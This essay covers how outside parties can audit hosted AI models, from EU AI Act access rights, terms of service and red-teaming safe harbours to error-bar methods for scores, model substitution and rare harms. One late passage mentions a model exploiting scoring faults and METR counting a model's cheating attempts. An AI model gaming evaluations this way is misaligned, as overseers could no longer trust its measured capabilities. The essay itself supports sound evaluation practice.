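By late November 2026, the Commission had announced requests for information but no evaluation under Article 92, though it could have begun one without announcing it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that three civil-society groups, joined by researchers and two members of the European Parliament, urged EU leaders to go further, with measures ranging from evaluations to market removal and fines. They also want the EU to be able to check developers' claims itself, because the most demanding duties depend on what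 developers declare about themselves.

The Commission can make little use of a right to a model's weights until it has secure test environments and enough people to use them. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), it is building its own environments. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people.

### Evaluators whom the developer appoints

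The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter requires signatories, in addition to their own tests, to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", as quoted in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises two exceptions. A developer may go without outside evaluators if its model is already proven to be comparably safe, or if reasonable efforts to secure evaluators fail.

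A new model can be much more biased than its predecessor, as DeepSeek's was in Facchini's audit, yet a developer might invoke the first exception by arguing that the two are comparable. Safety may also change between releases, and an outside test is one way to find out. A developer could benefit from the second exception by starting its search for evaluators late or by offering terms no independent evaluator would accept. That risk depends largely on how strictly the AI Office interprets "reasonable efforts".

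The code describes deep access, for example to the model's activations, gradients, token probabilities and chain of thought, and to the versions with the fewest safety measures. Activations and gradients belong to the highest level, AL3, in the scheme of Charnock and colleagues. But the code's list gives only examples of what may be adequate, so a developer could argue that a particular evaluation needs less.

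Signatories to the code carry out a full risk assessment before release and again under certain conditions. Between these assessments, they run lighter tests at set points, which need not follow the appendix with the rule on outside evaluators. A model could therefore go through several small updates after its last external test. The code also lets developers reuse parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate, so they must judge whether the model has changed enough to matter.

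Signatories must publish summaries of their risk assessments. These summaries give the developer's account of the results and may leave out the number of questions, the error bar or the evaluator's doubts.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code, but Meta has not, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's requirements, but can try to do so another way. Virkkunen treats outside testing of very capable models as a duty under the Act itself, so Meta may still have to hire evaluators.

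The AI Office is also working out which evaluators count as qualified and independent. In July 2026, it presented a proposed scoring system to experts from 19 organisations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says that evaluators should be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. This is a demanding standard because developers often pay for the work or supply free use of their models. The office answered questions about financial independence in its October report, but says its views may change.

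The European Commission has not yet settled the terms of closer cooperation. On 27 November, it invited proposals for a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluation, in which outsiders get employee-like access to a company for an extended period. Its *Call for participants* asks how long such access should last, which internal models and logs it should cover, and who should settle disputes about its scope. It also asks when a developer may redact or delay a report, and whether the report should state if the missing material affects the conclusions. An evaluator who signs a contract before the EU has answers will have to negotiate these points alone.

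Illinois SB 315 provides for annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. Like audits under New York's rule for hiring tools, these could be out of date well before the next ones are due.

A duty to hire an auditor also differs from a right to test the model. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own safety policy by reading documents and interviewing staff, without querying the model. That work can support a claim about the company's conduct, but it can't produce an estimate of how often the model gives dangerous answers, or an error bar for one. An auditor working under such a law should therefore settle in the contract whether the job includes querying the model and, if so, which version and how many times.

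Two California bills from 2025 dealt with auditors. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits. Such a body could have made access to the model a condition of certification, but only for developers that sought a certificate. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct by them. A register may help a developer or regulator find a reputable auditor, but it doesn't give the auditor access to the model.

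The White House accord of September 2026 is an even weaker source of rights because it is voluntary. Its six signatories, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to use an outside auditor. If a signatory denied the auditor access to a model, the auditor could complain publicly or resign, but couldn't enforce the accord in court.

### Researchers with an ordinary account

Most independent researchers have neither a regulator's power nor an invitation from the developer. They agree to the provider's terms when they open an account. In 2025, the business terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all allowed automated requests through the API. OpenAI's terms barred customers from extracting data by other methods, so testing the ChatGPT website with a script was less clearly permitted than testing through the API.

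OpenAI also barred customers from using its models' answers to develop competing models, and Anthropic and Google had similar clauses. These clauses rarely affect a university that only scores answers, but a rival developer has more reason to worry. An auditor who trains a small model on the collected answers, perhaps to grade later ones automatically, should check whether the provider would regard that model as a competitor.

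Safety testing causes the most difficulty. Anthropic's 2025 usage policy prohibited users from deliberately bypassing a model's guardrails to get harmful output unless they had prior authorisation. OpenAI and Google also prohibited attempts to get around their safety measures. Facchini's fairness audit did not require bypassing guardrails, because asking a model to judge a start-up pitch is an ordinary use. But a researcher testing how easily people can get weapon instructions from a model has to try to get them, which may break the rules.

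The provider can respond by suspending the account, which can bias the audit's result. Suppose an auditor plans 400 questions and loses the account after 250 because some of them looked dangerous. If the provider reacted to a particular kind of question, the 150 missing answers are not a random sample. Sending the questions in random order makes the first 250 more representative, but the auditor may still not know whether the provider began treating the account differently before closing it.

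*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers make two commitments to researchers who evaluate AI systems or attack them to find weaknesses (red teaming). A legal safe harbour would be a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow the developer's rules for disclosing problems. A technical safe harbour would protect the same researchers from losing their accounts. Developers could let independent bodies, such as universities, vet applicants, or they could give suspended researchers a transparent appeal.

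A promise not to sue researchers wouldn't be enough on its own, because a provider can stop a study much faster and more cheaply by closing an account than by going to court. A promise not to close researchers' accounts is harder to keep, since automated systems often decide which accounts to block.

The main objection to open permission is that it would protect people who misuse models. A criminal could claim to be doing research, and a provider can't tell from a prompt alone why somebody wants to know how to make a toxin. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection would cover only people who follow the disclosure rules and avoid causing harm, so somebody who used the answers for an attack would lose it. They add that the present rules deter honest researchers more than malicious users, who don't care about terms of service and can open another account.

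This is a good answer for the legal safe harbour, because a court or company can judge good faith afterwards. It is less convincing for the technical one, because a later finding of bad faith can't undo the disclosure if a model has given somebody a working recipe for a weapon. It seems reasonable to require advance vetting for the few subjects where a single answer could do great damage, and to protect other research, such as tests for bias or privacy leaks, without vetting.

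Longpre and colleagues report that OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to some research on model safety after seeing an early draft of their proposal, though they considered the extension's scope ambiguous. Developers have offered API credits more readily than safe harbours. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has given successful applicants up to $1,000 in credits, and Anthropic has run a similar programme for safety research. At the prices reported for API-TAIL, $1,000 would pay for more than 6,000 audits of 200 requests each, so cost is often a smaller obstacle than permission. Credit programmes also let the developer influence which projects go ahead, and applicants may hesitate to propose research that could embarrass it.

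*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a follow-up paper by Longpre and colleagues, covers what researchers should do after finding a flaw. It proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes at each developer that cover far more than security holes, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected. The shared system matters because the same attack often works on several companies' models. Reporting it to only one developer leaves the others exposed, but publishing it at once may help attackers.

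The standard form would also help auditors of hosted models because a developer can easily dismiss a complaint that "Claude gave a biased answer" if it can't reproduce the answer. A developer can try to reproduce it if the report includes the identifier, time, settings and exact prompt.

### What each can demand

| | Commission and its experts | Auditor hired by the developer | Researcher with an ordinary account |
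|---|---|---|---|
| Version stability | No express right, but the Commission can make it a condition of access | Whatever the contract provides | Only what the provider promises for pinned identifiers |
| Query volume | A minimum speed and throughput, if the Commission sets one | Whatever the contract provides; the EU code asks for adequate access | As many requests as the account's limits and the budget allow |
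| Notice of changes | No express right, but the Commission can make it a condition of access | Whatever the contract provides | The provider's retirement policy, which it can change |
| Freedom to publish | Experts must protect confidential information | Often needs the developer's approval | Usually free to publish, unless the terms forbid it, but may lose the account |

Researchers with the weakest access often have the most freedom to publish, while evaluators who have the developer's internal reports know more but may be unable to disclose what they know.

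None of the three, including the Commission, has an automatic right to a stable version. The Commission could require the developer to keep the tested version available until the reply period of at least 21 days has ended. Otherwise, the developer could dispute a finding about a model that nobody can test again.

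## How wide the margin should be and what to disclose

The ordinary error bar on the hypothetical 400-question audit was ± 4.5 points, which allows for the choice of questions and for chance in the model's answers. An auditor of a hosted model must also allow for day-to-day variation in the provider's service, for differences between hosts if the claim covers several, and for errors that more questions cannot reduce, such as undetected model substitution. The uncertainty margin is therefore an error bar with extra terms, plus stated limits on the errors that repeated testing cannot measure.

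### The random part

For a claim about one provider's service, the variance of the score (the square of its standard error) is

variance = item variance / n + run variance / (n × r) + day variance / d

Here n is the number of questions, r is the number of times the auditor asks each one, and d is the number of days of testing. Item variance measures how much the model's chance of a correct answer differs from question to question. Run variance measures how much its answers to the same question differ between attempts. Day variance measures how much its accuracy on all the questions shifts together from day to day, for example because the provider changed its routing.

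Two models can both score 70% but differ in how their results vary. One might always fail the same 30% of questions, so its run variance is zero. The other might have a 30% chance of failing each question, so its item variance is zero. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that users can work around predictable failures but not unpredictable ones.

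Miller (2024) gave the variance terms for items and runs. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) extends the principle to other choices, such as prompt wording, by dividing each source of variance by the number of times the evaluator has sampled it.

Suppose a service answers 70% of 400 questions correctly. In this invented example, the item variance is 0.15, the run variance is 0.06, and accuracy varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 2 points (a variance of 0.0004). For one run on one day, the total variance is 0.15/400 + 0.06/400 + 0.0004 = 0.000925. Its square root is 3.04 points, which multiplied by 1.96 gives a margin of ± 6.0 points. The usual formula gives ± 4.5 points because it leaves out the day term. One run on each of five days reduces the variance to 0.15/400 + 0.06/2,000 + 0.0004/5 = 0.000485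 and the margin to ± 4.3 points.

| Design | Requests | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 400 questions once, on one day | 400 | ± 6.0 points |
| 80 different questions on each of five days | 400 | ± 4.8 points |
| 400 questions five times, all on one day | 2,000 | ± 5.6 points |
| The same 400 questions on each of five days | 2,000 | ± 4.3 points |
| 400 different questions on each of five days | 2,000 | ± 2.7 points |

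Spreading 400 requests over five days narrows the margin from 6.0 to 4.8 points at no extra cost. Asking every question five times in one day costs five times as much and narrows it only to 5.6 points. Adding new questions helps most, if the auditor has them. With the same 400 questions, no number of repeats or days could bring the margin below 3.8 points, because the uncertainty from the choice of questions (the item term) would remain.

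The best balance between new questions and repeats depends on the test. NIST's *New Report* compares two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of models averaged about 83%. The models were fairly consistent on each word problem about tables but did much better on some than on others. They were less consistent on each problem about whether an argument was valid. An auditor would gain more from new questions on the tables test and from repeats on the arguments test.

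Leaving out the day term matters more in a larger audit. In the invented example, the usual 95% interval from a one-day audit of 400 questions would capture the service's long-run accuracy about 86% of the time. With 10,000 questions, the interval would shrink to ± 0.9 points and capture it only 34% of the time, because the daily variation would stay the same. Messing found the same pattern in simulations that left out the variance from prompts and graders. In tests on safety and political ideology, Messing found that the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small.

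### Estimating each term

An auditor must repeat at least some questions to separate item variance from run variance. *Brittlebench* (2026), a test of how rewording affects models, ran each version of each question only once, so it could not estimate run variance separately for API models.

Suppose the model gets one question right in four of five runs. The estimated run variance for that question is 0.8 × 0.2 × 5/4 = 0.20, where the last factor corrects for the small number of runs. The auditor averages this figure over all the questions to get the overall run variance. The item variance is the variance of the questions' average scores minus a fifth of the overall run variance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends reporting the two components separately, because a combined figure depends on how many runs the evaluator made.

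Miller advises against removing run variance by setting the temperature to zero, unless the audit is about the model at that temperature. In one of Miller's examples, a true-or-false test, this makes the model always right on the questions it usually gets right and always wrong on the rest. That triples the variance between questions, which repeats can't reduce.

Day-to-day variance is the hardest to estimate. One day's data cannot reveal it, because a bad day lowers the whole score and there is no other day to compare it with. Five days give only a rough estimate. In the invented audit, a typical set of five daily scores would be compatible with a true day-to-day standard deviation between about 0.7 and 6.6 points. The design with 80 different questions a day reduces the effect of bad days but can barely measure that effect, since chance alone would move each daily score by about 5 points.

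An auditor who has only one day can take a value from someone else's repeated tests and say so, or limit the claim to that day, which removes the day term. Published values vary widely. Messing cites a study in which differences in computing infrastructure alone produced standard deviations of up to nine points at a temperature of zero. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), which measures how stable models' reasoning is, found that differences between whole repeats explained only 0.6% of the variation in answers when it compared models. A share that small can still matter. In the invented example, the day term is only 0.2% of the variance of a single answer, but it adds 1.5 points to the one-day margin because asking more questions on the same day does not reduce it.

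The item term drops out if the claim concerns only those 400 questions, as it would if they were a complete licensing exam. The margin for the five-day audit then falls to ± 2.1 points if the auditor already knows the run and day variances. If the auditor has to estimate them from the five daily scores, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.78 and the margin is ± 2.9 points. NIST notes that two models can differ significantly on a fixed list of questions but not on all similar questions, so readers can't tell whether one model is better if a report gives only "accuracy" without saying which it means.

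A claim about several hosts needs another term, provider variance / k, where k is the number of hosts tested. *InfiCoEvalChain* (2026) similarly separates variation between runs under one configuration from shifts between configurations. Suppose accuracy varies between hosts with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the auditor tests three random hosts on five days each. The margin for the average host would be about ± 6.9 points, and the provider term would account for two thirds of the variance. Three hosts also give a very poor estimate of how much hosts differ. Given the wide spread between the hosts of gpt-oss-120b, separate results for each host are usually more useful than an average. The auditor can omit the provider term after testing every host the claim covers.

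The formula also assumes the questions are independent. If 400 questions concern 40 documents, and the model either understands a document or doesn't, the audit provides little more information than 40 questions would. The margin could then be as wide as ±14 points. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34.

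When a language model grades the answers, the margin should also include uncertainty from the grader. Messing had three models judge 141 responses for safety and found that disagreements involving the judges made up 73% of the variance in the average score. Using three judges and three wordings of the grading prompt, instead of one of each, roughly halved the standard error at nine times the cost. A much larger design, at 120 times the cost, reduced it by only another 5%. An auditor who can afford only one grader for the full set should at least regrade a sample with a second and report how much the score changes.

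### Small tests

The multiplier of 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, or bell curve, which describes averages well when there are many answers. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, criticised its use on small tests. They simulated thousands of evaluations with known true scores and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true score. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, and less often on smaller tests.

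The usual formula fails completely at the extremes. If a model answers 20 of 20 questions correctly, the formula gives 100% ± 0, as if there were no uncertainty. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, a different formula for proportions, or a Bayesian interval, which starts from a stated assumption about which scores are plausible and updates it with the data. The Wilson interval for 20 out of 20 runs from 84% to 100%. For 280 out of 400 it runs from 65.3% to 74.3%, close to the usual result, so the choice of formula matters little for the invented audit as a whole. It matters more if the auditor divides the 400 questions into 20 topics and reports a score for each.

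The Wilson interval, like the usual formula, covers the choice of questions and chance in the answers, but it has no term for changes in the service from day to day. Bayesian methods can include one. NIST uses a related approach, the generalised linear mixed model, which estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each model together. In NIST's tests, it gave narrower intervals than simple averaging. It relies on more assumptions, but the evaluator can check some of them. NIST asks evaluators to state which statistical model they used. For an auditor with one score to report, the variance formula is easier to explain and to check by hand.

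### Rare harms

An audit that finds no dangerous answers can't show that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so an auditor who sees none can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. For 300 trials, that limit is 1%. If a service answers a million such requests a day, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 dangerous answers a day. Lowering the limit to 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 trials without a dangerous answer.

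Statistical software may give a slightly higher limit, about 1.2% for 300 trials, because it usually defaults to a two-sided interval. If the auditor sees one event in 300 trials, the one-sided limit rises to about 1.6%.

The trials have to be independent. If 30 questions are asked ten times each, and the model always refuses some questions and always answers others, the 300 requests amount to only 30 trials and the limit is about 10%. If the grader catches only 80% of harmful answers, the limit for 300 clean trials rises from 1% to 1.25%.

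The rule applies only to the kind of request tested. A test of three hundred polite questions provides little evidence about what a determined attacker could obtain, since the attacker will keep trying the prompts most likely to work.

### Limits on errors that repetition cannot measure

Measurement scientists call an uncertainty Type A if they estimate it statistically from repeated readings, and Type B if they estimate it by other means, such as a manufacturer's specification or expert judgement. A day-to-day variance taken from someone else's study is a Type B estimate, and so is any limit on undetected substitution.

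Guidance on AI evaluation has so far covered the statistical part more fully. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft guide, AI 800-2, until 31 March 2026. According to Princeton University, the draft draws on NIST's general framework for measurement uncertainty and names two sources of variation, the choice of test items and the sampling of answers. It warns that the analysis may leave out other sources, such as prompt format, which can cause random or systematic variation. An auditor of a hosted model has to decide how large those other errors could be.

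**Substitution.** Suppose an identity test would reliably have caught a provider that substituted another model on 10% or more of requests, and the endpoint passed. Up to 10% of the answers could still have come from a substitute. If s is the service's true score, m the named model's score and q the substitute's, then in the worst case

s = 0.90m + 0.10q

The auditor doesn't know q, so the named model's score, m, lies between (s − 0.10)/0.90, if the substitute got everything right, and s/0.90, if it got everything wrong. The five-day audit put s between 65.7% and 74.3%, so m lies between (65.7 − 10)/0.90 = 61.9% and 74.3/0.90 = 82.6%.

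The range narrows if the auditor knows something about the likely substitute. Providers have little reason to substitute a better model, and the auditor may be able to test the cheaper models. If the substitute is weaker than the named model by at most 30 points, it lowers the service's score by at most 3 points, so m lies between 65.7% and 77.3%.

| Smallest substitution the test would have caught | Nothing known about the substitute | Substitute weaker by 0 to 30 points |
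|---|---|---|
| 5% | 63.9% to 78.2% | 65.7% to 75.8% |
| 10% | 61.9% to 82.6% | 65.7% to 77.3% |
| 25% | 54.3% to 99.1% | 65.7% to 81.8% |

These figures assume that the provider chooses at random which requests go to the substitute. A provider might instead send only the hardest questions to the named model, or only the longest ones to the substitute. The named model could then have done unusually well or badly on the questions it never received. With 10% substitution, the widest possible range runs from s − 0.10 to s + 0.10, or from 55.7% to 84.3%.

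"Reliably" also needs a number. *API-TAIL*'s power against 10% substitution was at least 0.69 in most of the cases tested, but zero in one. A provider that substituted 10% of its answers would pass a test with a power of 0.69 about 31% of the time, and would pass three independent tests about 3% of the time. With the statistical interval's 5% error rate added, the auditor has at most about an 8% chance of publishing a range that misses the named model's score. Repeating the test doesn't help if it can't detect the substitute, so the report should name the substitutes for which the auditor knows the test's power.

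A claim about the service as delivered needs no extra margin for the chance that the provider substitutes another model. Customers receive the substitute's answers too, so those answers belong in the score. The auditor still has to assume that the provider treats the audit like other traffic, which is a reason to use an ordinary account and natural prompts.

An outside auditor of a closed model has no trusted copy to compare the service with, and so no basis for the 10% limit. The auditor can report the service's score and disclose that only the provider's statement links the service to the named model. Signed proof from the hardware, or a supervised test on the developer's premises, could support a stronger claim.

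**Version changes.** A change-detection test can similarly miss small updates. Suppose the auditor's test would have caught any update that moved accuracy by 3 points or more, and found none. A smaller update during the audit would make the score an average across two versions, and either version's accuracy could differ from that average by almost 3 points. A claim about the version in service on the last day therefore needs another 3 points on each side, which widens the five-day range to 62.7%–77.3%. A claim about average accuracy over the audit period needs no extra margin.

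The auditor first has to convert the check's sensitivity into points of accuracy. A method that tracks token probabilities may detect one step of fine-tuning, but it can't show whether the change affects the exam score. With an open-weight model, the auditor can make slightly altered copies, run both the check and the exam on each, and see how large a drop in accuracy the check would miss. With a closed model, the auditor can only report which kinds of change the check has caught elsewhere.

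**Missing answers.** The auditor knows which questions went unanswered, so no test is needed. If eight of the 400 questions went unanswered, scoring them all as wrong and then all as right gives a range 2 points wide for the named model's score. The same method gave the range of 70% to 80% when a filter declined 40 questions.

Metrologists often convert a Type B limit into a standard deviation and combine it with the others by taking the square root of the sum of their squares. If the substitute lowered the score by 0 to 3 points, with all values equally likely, the combined interval for the named model would run from 66.9% to 76.1%, which is narrower than the 65.7% to 77.3% obtained by adding the limit in full. But this assumes that a small shift is as likely as a large one. The auditor has no evidence for that, and it is especially doubtful if the provider saves money by substituting as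 much as it can without detection. Adding the limits in full is safer. The report should also show each limit separately, so that readers who trust the provider can leave out the substitution term.

### Capability as a lower bound

Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is, so the right form for the result is a lower bound. Widening the error bar equally on both sides would suggest that the model's strongest performance might be well below what it has already shown. For the five-day audit, the one-sided 95% bound is 70 − 1.645 × 2.2 = 66.4, so the auditor can report that the model is capable of scoring at least 66% on such questions.

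OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation a measurement failure, and recommends reporting a result as a lower bound if scores are still rising with more effort. For example, on OpenAI's simulated networks, GPT-5.5 did better in long tasks when the harness condensed earlier work so that the model could keep track of it. Testing it without that feature would have understated its ability.

The lower bound fails if something has inflated the score. A model may have seen the questions in training or exploited a fault in the scoring, so the auditor has to check for both. The auditor can also inflate the score by trying many prompts on the same questions and reporting the best result, which will be partly due to luck. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests using 70% to 80%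 of the questions to tune the prompts and keeping the rest for the final test.

With 400 questions, that might leave 100 for measuring the result, and the ordinary error bar would grow from ± 4.5 to ± 9.0 points. The Network describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more. An auditor who can tune the prompts on 100 questions and test on 300 would get ± 5.2 points.

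Other choices, such as how METR counted GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating attempts, could raise or lower the score. Messing suggests reporting the result under each defensible choice alongside the main result.

Governments often want an upper bound on a model's capabilities, such as an assurance that it cannot help an amateur build a weapon. Evaluators cannot establish this by querying a public endpoint, however many questions they ask. They can make the claim more plausible by switching off the filters, fine-tuning the model and showing that further effort no longer raises the score. Even then, the conclusion depends on a judgement that nobody will find a much better way to elicit those capabilities.

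### A change between two audits

When an auditor compares this year's score with last year's, both scores contain random error. Suppose each audit used 400 questions on five days, with the same invented variances. With new questions each time, the margin on the difference is ± 6.1 points. Reusing the questions cancels part of the item term, because a question that was hard last year is probably still hard. If the model's chances of success on individual questions correlate at 0.5 between the two years, the margin falls to ± 4.8 points. The auditor would then detect a true fall of 5 points only a little more than half the time.

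The correlation will be higher if the provider has changed the model only a little, so small changes in the same model are easier to detect than equally small differences between unrelated models. But if the reused questions have leaked into the training data in the meantime, the model may seem to have improved.

An auditor who finds no significant difference should still report the interval, because a result of 0 ± 4.8 points doesn't rule out a fall of 4. Facchini's strictest test of gpt-4.1, for example, could easily have missed a real change.

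### Do wide margins make an audit useless?

A range as wide as 61.9% to 82.6% can still be useful to a buyer, depending on the score the buyer needs. A buyer who needs at least 60% has an answer, because the whole range is above that. A buyer who needs 75% from the service also has an answer, because the service's range ends at 74.3%. The audit is inconclusive only for a buyer whose threshold lies inside the relevant range, and that buyer would be wrong to rely on a narrower figure. Someone might still object that a developer can dismiss any unwelcome result as falling within the margin.

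Many findings also hold even when the margin is wide. Facchini's comparison changed only the founder's details, so a fault that lowered all the amounts equally would not have created the advantage for elite graduates. One working recipe for a weapon proves that a model can produce it, however wide the error bar on the average.

The second part of the objection is stronger. If the public has to prove that a model is harmful, every extra point of uncertainty helps the developer. But itemising the margin shows who could reduce each part of it. In the five-day audit, the statistical part is ± 4.3 points, which the auditor could narrow by asking more questions. The rest of the range for the named model is there because the auditor has no proof that this was the model tested. The provider could supply that proof. If it dismisses the result because the range is wide but refuses to supply the proof,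 the report should say so.

Regulators can also change who benefits from uncertainty by placing the burden of proof on the developer. Suppose a rule requires a developer to show that fewer than 1% of answers to a given kind of request are dangerous. If 100 trials produce no dangerous answers, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, so the developer hasn't met the standard and has a reason to pay for more trials or grant better access. The regulator has to set the threshold and the method before the test, or each side will argue afterwards for the margin that suits it.

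A narrow margin is easier to discredit than a wide one. If an auditor reports 70% ± 4.5 points after testing on a single day, and the developer repeats the test on a better day and gets 76%, the audit looks wrong. Once day-to-day variation is included, the margin on the difference between two such one-day tests is at least 6.5 points, even if both use the same questions, so a 6-point gap falls within it.

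Cautious auditors risk widening the margin for every imaginable error until no result could prove them wrong. They can avoid this by giving a reason and a number for each limit and leaving out errors that don't affect the claim.

### What to disclose

The rules from cloud benchmarking on repeats, dates and settings apply here, but a hosted model needs a few more lines. This is how the invented five-day audit might fill them in, if the model had open weights:

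| Line | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier and returned version | The identifier sent, and the model name returned, which was the same in all 2,000 responses |
| Provider and region | The host's name; region unknown |
| Dates | Five days chosen at random in September 2026, with the time of every request |
| Settings | Temperature 1.0, a limit of 32,000 output tokens, no system prompt from the auditor; precision unknown |
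| Harness | Code version, full prompts, the rule for reading answers; filters on |
| Repeats | 400 questions, each asked once a day |
| Failed calls | 12 first attempts out of 2,000, all counted as wrong |
| Identity test and its power | Passed three times; power 0.69 each time against 10% substitution by the named substitute |
| Access refused | The host declined to state its precision |
| Developer review | Nobody outside the audit team saw or approved the report |
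| Re-audit trigger | A new version name, a failed monthly check or the passing of 12 months |

An entry of "unknown" is useful because it shows which errors the auditor could not rule out. The entry on developer review should list who could correct, delay or block the report, even if they changed nothing. If a contract prevents the auditor from describing the access, the auditor should at least disclose in the report that the restriction exists.

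The Network advises evaluators to keep the full logs, including those of any model that graded the answers, as well as the summary. Singh and Vempati needed such logs to check how their harness handled formatting marks around otherwise usable answers. Removing the marks before scoring raised the number of passes on one set of tasks from 2 to 11 out of 85. They could run the check only on 17 models they had served locally, because they had no common archive of raw responses from the hosted ones.

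The Network does not say which of its recommendations an evaluator with little money should follow first. For a hosted model, the best candidate is saving the raw responses with their times and returned model names, because nobody can collect them again once the provider retires the model.

Every report needs all eleven lines. The last column of the table below gives the ones on which each claim depends most.

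| Claim | Least access needed | Margin | Most important disclosure lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| The service scored 70% in this period | An ordinary account | Item, run and day terms, plus a provider term if the claim covers several hosts | Provider and region, dates, repeats, failed calls, re-audit trigger |
| The named model scores 70% | An ordinary account and a trusted copy of the weights for the identity test; for a closed model, signed proof or a supervised test | The same random terms, plus limits for substitution, version changes and missing answers | Identifier and returned version, settings, failed calls, identity test and its power, access refused |
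| The model is capable of at least 66% | An ordinary account, if filters don't block the task; otherwise a version with the filters off | A one-sided lower bound, after checks for cheating and leaked questions | Settings, harness, repeats, access refused, developer review |
| The score has changed since the last audit | An ordinary account on both dates, and the stored questions and answers | The random terms of both audits, less what shared questions cancel | Identifier and returned version, dates, settings, harness, repeats, re-audit trigger |
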